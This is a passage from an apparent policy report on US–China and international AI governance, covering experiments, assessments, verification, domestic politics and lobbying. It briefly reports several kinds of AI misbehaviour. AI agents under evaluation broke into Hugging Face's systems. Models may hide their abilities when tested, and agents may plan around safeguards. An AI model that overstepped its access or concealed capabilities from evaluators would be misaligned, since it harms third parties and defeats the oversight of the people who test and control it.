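| 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

By this calculation, a €1 chip is no longer worth its price when the range exceeds about 16 chips, and no group succeeded with a range wider than that. Each version had only ten groups, so the 40 per cent figure represents four groups.

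Hurlstone and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to real negotiations, in which scientists learn more as the talks go on. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they had to contribute $120 between them, while others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed this range. Ninety per cent of the groups with a known threshold contributed at least $120, compared with 30 per cent of the uncertain groups that received no warning. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised this only to 40 per cent, while one that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised it to 70 per cent. The last increase was large but not statistically significant, again because there were so few groups.

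These experimental results suggest that governments would gain more from agreeing on where the danger begins than from issuing another warning about how severe it is. At Bletchley, they warned of catastrophic harm without saying at what point it might begin. The Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds was closer to the approach these results support, but the plan lapsed.

AI differs from the game in three ways. The players accepted the odds they were given, whereas governments disagree about whether a threshold for catastrophe exists at all. The players' contributions were also added together, but a single AI developer could cross the threshold while everyone else held back. This makes an unknown threshold more dangerous, though it makes a known one easier to respect, because a government that was certain it would lose control of a particular model would not want to build it, whatever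 its rivals did. Finally, AI developers can gain by getting ahead of their rivals, which the players could not.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between two AI companies and includes such a prize. It examines when companies would slow down without government intervention. In one pattern of behaviour, the leading company races until its technology is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Companies could follow this rule only if they knew what level of technology safety research can handle, and nobody can currently measure that.

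### Uncertainty about who will win

Uncertainty can also help negotiators. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, argued that states find it easier to agree on rules when they cannot foresee how the rules will affect them, a condition political scientists call a veil of uncertainty. A government that may end up either strong or weak has reason to want terms it could accept in both cases. Both this argument and the experiments can be right, because the argument concerns uncertainty about who will gain or lose, while the experiments concern uncertainty about where the danger lies.

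Dasdan applies the idea to AI and argues that even the current leaders should expect to lose from an uncontrolled race. The example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came unexpectedly close to the best American ones in early 2025. Restraint looks more attractive to a leading country if its lead can shrink so suddenly.

The veil of uncertainty favours agreement only if both sides admit that they do not know who would win a race. Suppose winning is worth 8, losing 0 and mutual restraint 4.5. At even odds, racing is worth 4 and both governments should prefer restraint. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, racing looks worth 4.8 and both refuse restraint, although their estimates cannot both be right. American and Chinese officials seem closer to this second case, since each side has some reason to believe that its position will improve over time.

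*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a theoretical study of when states would pause, finds that the temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when two countries are level. It also finds that a leading country may pause on its own if it fears catastrophe and is confident of staying ahead. Uncertainty about who will win makes fair rules easier to accept in principle, but a close race may also give each side a stronger motive to break them. Better science could have mixed effects too, because tests that show where the danger begins would also show which country is nearest to it.

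### What the scientific assessments agree on

Three international assessments published in 2026 tried to give governments a common account of the risks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) belongs to the oldest series, which began at Bletchley. Its advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control of the content.

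The UN panel has wider political support but a more difficult relationship with the United States. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members include two Americans and two Chinese. They describe their July report as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

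The 2026 Singapore Consensus came from a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of government safety institutes and of American and Chinese companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on which safety research is most urgent, and said that their document was not about policy.

The three assessments agree that AI is improving faster than the means of testing and controlling it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It cites the Bengio report in describing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on incomplete evidence or wait until it may be too late. Many countries are involved in the assessments, but the three are not independent of one another, since the computer scientist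 Yoshua Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second and sat on the steering committee of the third.

Scientists are also least certain where a treaty would need the most precision. The UN panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. In the experiments' terms, scientists have persuaded many governments that there may be a threshold, but haven't much narrowed the range in which it could lie. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel cannot help with the weapons talks.

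None of these three documents has clearly influenced a negotiation. The Bengio report appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither risk nor safety. The UN panel published its report five days before the Global Dialogue, where governments had no text to negotiate. The Singapore document has had the least opportunity to affect a treaty, since it sets priorities for researchers and funders.

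The UN panel's brief on loss of control is the most plausible example of the panel's work having an effect. The panel released it on 21 September, three days before Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in their trade consultations, and neither government credited the panel. The brief analysed an event in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and the break-in itself probably did more than the brief to get leaders' attention.

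### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in making them: ASML for the most advanced manufacturing machines, TSMC for production and Nvidia for design. These companies' sales records could give two governments a reasonable starting count. But the count would miss smuggled chips and could miss those that China makes for itself, and it would not show what any chip was computing.

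Engineers might close that gap by building controls into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements based on secure devices that would check whether a chip's work follows agreed rules. The chips already in data centres were not designed for such checks. Each government would also need proof that the other had not designed a secret way to bypass the device.

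How quickly such a system must detect cheating depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is. In a simplified version of the paper's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a cheating government would have a 90 per cent chance of winning, it gains by cheating unless it sees at least a 26 per cent chance that victory would end in catastrophe. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent, it would do better to keep the agreement even if it saw no danger at all. Disputes about risk make verification harder, because a government that dismisses the danger has to be monitored more closely.

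Large training runs are harder to check than chips, but they need big data centres, which satellites can see, and a great deal of electricity. An inspector could also ask for the records of a run and check them by repeating small parts of it. A developer could try to evade these checks by dividing the run among several sites. More fundamentally, a limit on training does not cover the computation a model uses afterwards to work through a problem, which the UN panel identifies as a growing source of ability.

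Tests of finished models come closest to measuring danger but are the least reliable, for several reasons the panel lists. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Developers set their own limits for acceptable risk, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty inside a model, but this requires access that companies and rival governments are least willing to grant. If the developer publishes the weights, others can retrain the model, so a good result applies only to the version tested.

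The easier something is to verify, the less it reveals about whether a model is dangerous. The two presidents' 2026 agreements provide for none of these checks, so a promise to limit frontier development would rest on trust.

### Research that rivals could share

Scientists from rival countries could work on some of these problems together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks for a government that allows this. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

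Safety research can also create risks. Training models on human feedback made them better at following people's wishes, but also more capable and useful. Testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive information about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for joint work. This seems reasonable because two governments can agree on how to report an incident or inspect a data centre without showing each other their best models, and because neither will trust a verification method that the other designed alone.

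The American and Chinese governments can build on existing research ties. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Treasury Secretary Bessent has expressed hope that the two governments would exchange testing methods. That would be riskier than it sounds if the exchange included the questions used to test for weapons knowledge. Sharing only how to run and report tests would reveal less.

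### Keeping rules up to date

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become 11 to 64 times as long in two years, the time the EU took to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after its adoption.

Even the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had trouble keeping up with AI developments. In July 2026, its main example of AI systems violating safety instructions came from laboratory tests. Less than three months later, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face incident, which occurred outside the laboratory, had involved a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe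 loss of control, but it doubted that safeguards designed today would work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

Rapid change is a good reason to use texts that governments can revise without ratification, but soft law has not kept pace either, as the missing Seoul thresholds show. Governments can also write binding rules that last. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, including any invented after the treaty was written. A ban on helping people make biological weapons could apply to future AI models in the same way. This approach is less useful against loss of control, because nobody intends it.

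### Complex subjects that did get treaties

Complexity alone does not prevent strong agreements, as the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons show. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and gives inspectors wide powers, according to Wasil and colleagues, and the START treaties regulated thousands of warheads and missiles in great detail. Countries also agreed to the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still working out the danger it addressed.

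But technical problems can delay a treaty for years. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control, though better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made the experiment possible.

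Negotiations on technically simple subjects can also produce weak agreements. Anti-personnel mines are easy to define and their harm is well documented, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty that bans them. Complexity therefore cannot fully explain weak agreements on AI. A government that dislikes a rule can also claim that the science is too uncertain to justify it.

AI models are harder to inspect than older weapons such as missiles because they can behave differently when they are being tested and can be copied in minutes. Governments could probably learn to count chips and monitor data centres if they wanted an agreement badly enough. But with today's tests, even two governments that trusted each other completely could not be sure that a frontier model was safe.

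## Domestic politics

Even if negotiators solved these technical problems, they would still have to get their agreement accepted at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and also with legislators, officials and interest groups at home. A move that makes sense in one negotiation can be disastrous in the other.

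### How the two levels interact

A government's win-set is the set of international agreements it could get accepted at home. Acceptance may require a formal vote, but Putnam also counts the informal consent of anyone whose cooperation is needed, such as a ministry or a trade union. Non-democratic governments therefore have win-sets too. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

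Suppose countries A and B are negotiating limits on frontier AI, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a ban on new models). A's government could get anything from 0 to 4 accepted. B's voters want action, so its government could defend anything from 3 to 8, but nothing weaker. A deal has to lie where the win-sets overlap:

| Situation | A can accept | B can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
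| Starting point | 0 to 4 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 4 |
| A's limit falls slightly | 0 to 3.2 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 3.2 |
| A's limit falls to 2 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 8 | None |
| B's voters reject anything below 5 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 8 | None |

If A prefers looser rules, the slight fall in its limit helps its negotiator. If the two sides had planned to agree on the midpoint, the deal would move from 3.5 to 3.1. Putnam gives the example of the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, when American negotiators warned Panama that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set is risky, because if A's limit falls further, to 2, no deal is acceptable to both sides. The last row of the table shows that public pressure for strict AI safety rules can prevent a deal as well as encourage one.

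Putnam also distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. Better monitoring does little about this problem, because the other government has to judge whether the leader can win that approval.

### How the United States approves agreements

American law makes a treaty unusually hard to approve. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a resolution of ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If the Senate approves it, the president then decides whether to ratify the treaty. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although polls at the time showed large majorities in favour of it.

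Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which can bind the country without that vote. Presidents also make many non-binding arrangements. Congress has required the government to report its executive agreements since 1972, but the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* notes that administrations often miss the deadlines, sometimes by months.

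The president could therefore set up the AI incident channel with China without asking the Senate. The president could also promise a cap on the size of new models in an executive agreement, but would probably need Congress to pass a law imposing it on companies.

Some members of Congress are open to an agreement. Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, told Semafor in May 2026 that the United States and China needed to talk about parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Critics on the right disagree about whether to sign anything. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urges Trump and Xi to make a strong agreement to end the AI race. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, recommends talking but signing nothing, because outsiders could not tell a compliant research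 programme from one that broke the rules.

Congress would be harder to persuade on chip exports, one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for limits. Lawfare describes a series of bills stricter than the administration's policy. One of them, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate but did not become law. ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* reports that lawmakers have also been writing safeguards into legislation on China because they expect the president to be flexible. Such limits reduce what an American negotiator can offer.

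### Reversals in Washington

American AI policy has changed direction with the presidency. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Within weeks the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later he partly changed course with an order under which companies voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the resulting evaluation process as contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

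Foreign governments must consider how long an American commitment will last. A new president can drop an executive agreement or a non-binding understanding, as Trump dropped the Iran deal in 2018, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. Senate approval offers only limited protection, since Trump withdrew in 2019 from the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. China therefore has reason to prefer agreements that benefit it quickly or require it to give up little.

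State laws are more stable because a president cannot repeal them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

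U.S. states cannot make treaties, but their laws could make it easier for the federal government to accept one. A company that already reports incidents to New York would lose little if the federal government promised other countries that companies would report them. State laws could also complicate negotiations if Congress replaced them with a weaker national standard and companies then insisted that they could accept nothing stricter.

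### What American voters want

Pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) cover adults in general. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) is a survey of likely voters.

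| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September | Adults nationwide | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
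| AI Policy Institute, June | The same | Should the US coordinate with allies on standards? | 55% yes, 26% no |
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% independently |
| Pew, June | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 22% not too or not at all |

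(The questions are shortened.) The AI Policy Institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, which is less reliable than random sampling, but the other polls also found that large majorities want the government to regulate AI companies. Support for working with other countries is much weaker.

The two questions on coordination produced similar support but very different levels of opposition. The Fox News poll made people choose between two options, whereas the AI Policy Institute let them say they were unsure and asked only about allies. Neither result shows what voters would think of a binding treaty with China.

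The split between the parties matters more for a treaty than overall public opinion, because a treaty needs votes from both parties in the Senate. The views of Republican voters could therefore determine whether it is ratified, even if most Americans supported it. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI.

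Mentioning foreign competition seems to make people more cautious about rules. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found more support for rules in a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, who generally chose regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. The two pollsters asked different questions of different samples seven months apart, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

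Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent did so when the alternative was mandatory standards. Many people who say they support a pause might therefore accept much weaker regulation.

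### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI seems to have decided few votes, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

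The elections had less effect on international agreements. Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, still decides whether to negotiate. The House has no vote on treaties. Congress can pass domestic rules over Trump's veto only with two-thirds of both houses, which would require Republican votes.

### China: information control and growth

China's leaders face no competitive elections and no open resistance from the legislature, so they can easily get an agreement formally approved. China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, for example. It is harder to know what the Communist Party's leadership and the main state agencies will accept.

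China's leadership wants to control information, and since 2023 it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine the state. Chinese developers are therefore used to government reviews before release, and a treaty requiring such reviews would change less for them than for American companies. But foreign inspectors who examined a Chinese model could also learn how the authorities control what it says, so Beijing would probably accept mandatory testing much more readily than testing by outsiders.

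The Chinese government is also counting on AI for economic growth. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A treaty that restricted the use of AI across the economy would conflict directly with these targets. A limit on a few of the largest training runs would conflict with them much less, at least if existing models were good enough for most businesses.

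China's bureaucracy could slow down an agreement too. The Asia Society says that the internet regulator, several economic and science ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army all have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks. Much of their bargaining happens in private, so foreign negotiators cannot easily tell whether a Chinese refusal reflects a real domestic constraint. Opposition in the US Senate is easier to verify because votes there are public.

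### Europe's retreat from strict rules

The EU has the strictest AI law of the major economies, but its leaders increasingly worry that regulation holds European companies back. A 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, gave this concern more political weight. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the shift to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and worries about economic growth. They see a similar change in Britain, where the government promised AI regulation but has focused on attracting American investment.

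The AI Act made it easy for the EU to ratify the Council of Europe convention. But as the EU loosens its own law, it will find it harder to accept strict international duties, or to ask other governments for rules it has itself postponed. A treaty that bound American and Chinese companies equally might still appeal to European leaders, because it would put their own companies at less of a disadvantage.

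### Whether public pressure produces agreements abroad

Public concern has sometimes helped to bring about a treaty. Fear of radioactive fallout in the 1950s and early 1960s put pressure on governments to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and the US Senate approved a ban in 1963 by 80 votes to 19. But the ban allowed underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union continued for decades. The treaty removed the danger that most alarmed the public but did little to slow the arms race.

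A shallow agreement on AI may be enough to satisfy voters if they mainly want to see their leaders doing something about it. Fears of catastrophe pushed AI up the agenda before the September summit, yet the resulting dialogue and incident channel did not require Trump to restrain American companies.

Political pressure has so far produced stricter rules at home than abroad. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier developers, while the US government has accepted no binding international limits. A legislature can deal with many of the issues in the 2026 campaign alone, such as electricity bills and children's safety. A national law also doesn't require China's consent, and even people who worry about loss of control may find it natural to start with companies in their own country.

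*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for a deliberately modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". If each country made its own rules, neither would need to ratify a common text. But a government that fears losing a race has little reason to adopt burdensome rules on its own.

International talks can also help politicians who already want stricter rules at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy it had promised, but probably could not have carried it out so soon without the deal. American supporters of AI regulation are in a similar position. The main argument against them is that China would pull ahead, and a matching Chinese commitment would weaken that argument.

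Domestic laws can lead to agreements as well. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, which gave it a reason to want other countries to do the same. In the example above, if country A already had a law at strictness 3, its government could accept an agreement at 3 without requiring more of its companies. The agreement could still have depth for B, though it would have none for A.

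Europe's experience suggests that strict domestic rules are hard to maintain if competitors do not adopt them. If Congress passed a strong law on frontier AI in 2027, American companies would probably complain that their Chinese rivals did not have to follow it. Lawmakers could then weaken the law or press the president to seek similar limits from China.

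## Industry influence

Frontier AI companies have no vote on the limits governments might agree to impose on them, but they try to shape the rules beforehand. They lobby officials, fund election campaigns, hold information regulators need, decide where to invest, and sometimes sign international texts themselves. They have mostly pushed for weaker rules, though not always.

### Lobbying and campaign money

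OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies at the start of the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

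These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. If a rule would cost a company $1 billion, spending $7.5 million to oppose it pays off on average when it lowers the rule's chance of passing by more than 0.75 percentage points. But the totals don't show how much the companies spent lobbying on AI safety, because they also lobby on competition law, data centres and much else.

Campaign money is more clearly aimed at AI rules. Two rival networks of political groups spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). One, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. It aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*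 (2026). The other, Public First, favours regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI. He lost his primary but thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed also lost in November. Money could still matter more for a treaty than for ordinary legislation, because opponents of a treaty need only 34 senators to block it.

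Wilkinson and colleagues put the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at $175 million in 2025. Their source is a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the original figure as €151 million, up from €97 million in 2021. Companies declare these budgets themselves, and the total covers the whole digital industry, not just AI. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives €73 million a year, but it counts only the 23 biggest spenders.

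Wilkinson and colleagues also compare private investment with public spending on oversight. Some of their figures are better sourced than others:

| Figure | Source they give |
|---|---|
| $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 | A Goldman Sachs article of December 2025 |
| $100 billion for a single future training run | A 2023 Wired article headlined "OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over" |
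| €1 billion to implement and enforce the EU's AI Act | None |
| £100 million over two years for Britain's AI safety institute | None |

The Wired headline fits badly with a forecast of ever larger training runs, so that figure is best left out of the comparison. The Goldman Sachs figure is a forecast of spending on data centres and equipment, which a regulator does not have to match. A regulator needs enough staff and computing power to test the models, which costs much less, though many governments have not spent even that amount.

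### Information, investment and help from Washington

Regulators often depend on companies to tell them what a model can do. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that agencies cannot hire enough technical staff or force companies to hand over training data and test results. Their argument describes most countries fairly well but is too sweeping for the EU, where the AI Act obliges developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. Dependence on companies also affects international talks, because a government that wants to propose a threshold for dangerous models may have to ask its own companies where to set it, and they know which thresholds would exempt their next model.

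Companies can also influence governments because they can invest elsewhere. They can threaten to build data centres or launch products in other countries first, or warn that local firms will fail. These threats are more credible than moving a head office, which would not free a company from the AI Act because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU. A company need not make such threats openly if ministers already worry about growth.

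American companies have another advantage in Europe, which is that their government sometimes argues for them. In February 2025, the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it, according to LobbyControl. Two months later, Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission opposing its draft code for AI developers. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and discourage other countries from building rival systems from scratch, as Hajdari noted. The US government has its own reasons for wanting American AI to spread, so these actions don't prove that companies dictated its policy, but foreign negotiators face much the same demands either way.

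### The fight over the EU AI Act

The best-documented case of AI companies changing a government's position comes from the EU. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated systems according to their use. A year later France, which then chaired the council of member states, proposed rules for foundation models (now usually called general-purpose models) regardless of their use. That summer, in a document quoted by TIME, Google objected that such systems were "not themselves high-risk".

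After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to regulate all foundation models under the AI Act. More than 150 executives signed an open letter opposing Parliament's text. One of the organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a part-owner of Mistral, a new French AI company. He had said in office that Europe needed more regulation, but now warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

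Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had unusually good access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or senior officials from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the German government took up the same argument. France now opposed the kind of rule it had proposed in 2022.

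The Commission tried a compromise with light rules for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 9 November, opposition from France, Germany and Italy broke up a negotiating session, which the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm. The three governments then circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation", according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. On 19 November, the Commission retreated to a voluntary code for the most powerful models. The Parliament resisted, and the two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

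| Position | Most general-purpose models | The most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights | The same |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Published information and codes of conduct, without initial penalties | The same |
| Commission, 19 November 2023 | Light regulation | An additional voluntary code |
| Final law | Binding transparency rules | Binding duties to test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents |

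The three governments therefore lost on their main demand. Wilkinson and colleagues write that France and Germany "successfully lobbied" to weaken these rules, but the commentary they cite dates from 27 November, before the deal. Corporate Europe Observatory has better evidence that the rules were weakened. It found that most of the Parliament's binding duties had been dropped and that only one model, GPT-4, then met the size threshold for the stricter rules, though many models have since passed it. The heads of Mistral and Aleph Alpha both said they could accept the result.

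The companies' influence is hard to separate from what the governments already wanted. France had promised €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany was nearly doubling its research funding. In 2022, Google had made a similar case against regulating models, but ministers were probably more receptive to it from firms they hoped would compete with Google.

According to Agence Europe, the three countries also based their paper's proposal on the G7's Hiroshima principles, then a few weeks old. This supports critics who fear that voluntary international texts will replace binding rules, although this attempt failed.

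The argument resumed over the Act's voluntary code of practice. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In March 2025 several lawmakers behind the Act protested that a new draft had made some tests voluntary, and warned of harm to elections and freedom of information (Fortune, 2025). The final code of July 2025 still requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves them more discretion over other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Industry pressure seems to have weakened the protection of rights more than the rules on catastrophic risk. Meta, unlike most large developers, refused to sign the code.

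### What companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed their own international text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies joined later. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit, so of the two texts, only the companies' had signatories from both critical states.

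The companies also promised more than the governments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to back it up.

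METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has tracked what followed. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy for frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for the other eight:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
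| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |

The companies with the most advanced American models had all published safety frameworks, so the 60 per cent publication rate understates how much of frontier development the frameworks cover. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had published one, although the text had looked like common ground between American and Chinese developers.

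The promise to publish a framework is also the easiest to check. METR says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its content. Each company chose its own thresholds and can revise them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has ever held back a model because of them. Mistral's record is awkward for those who preferred self-regulation in 2023, because the company argued against binding rules on models and then missed the deadline for a voluntary commitment. It did sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by the AI Act.

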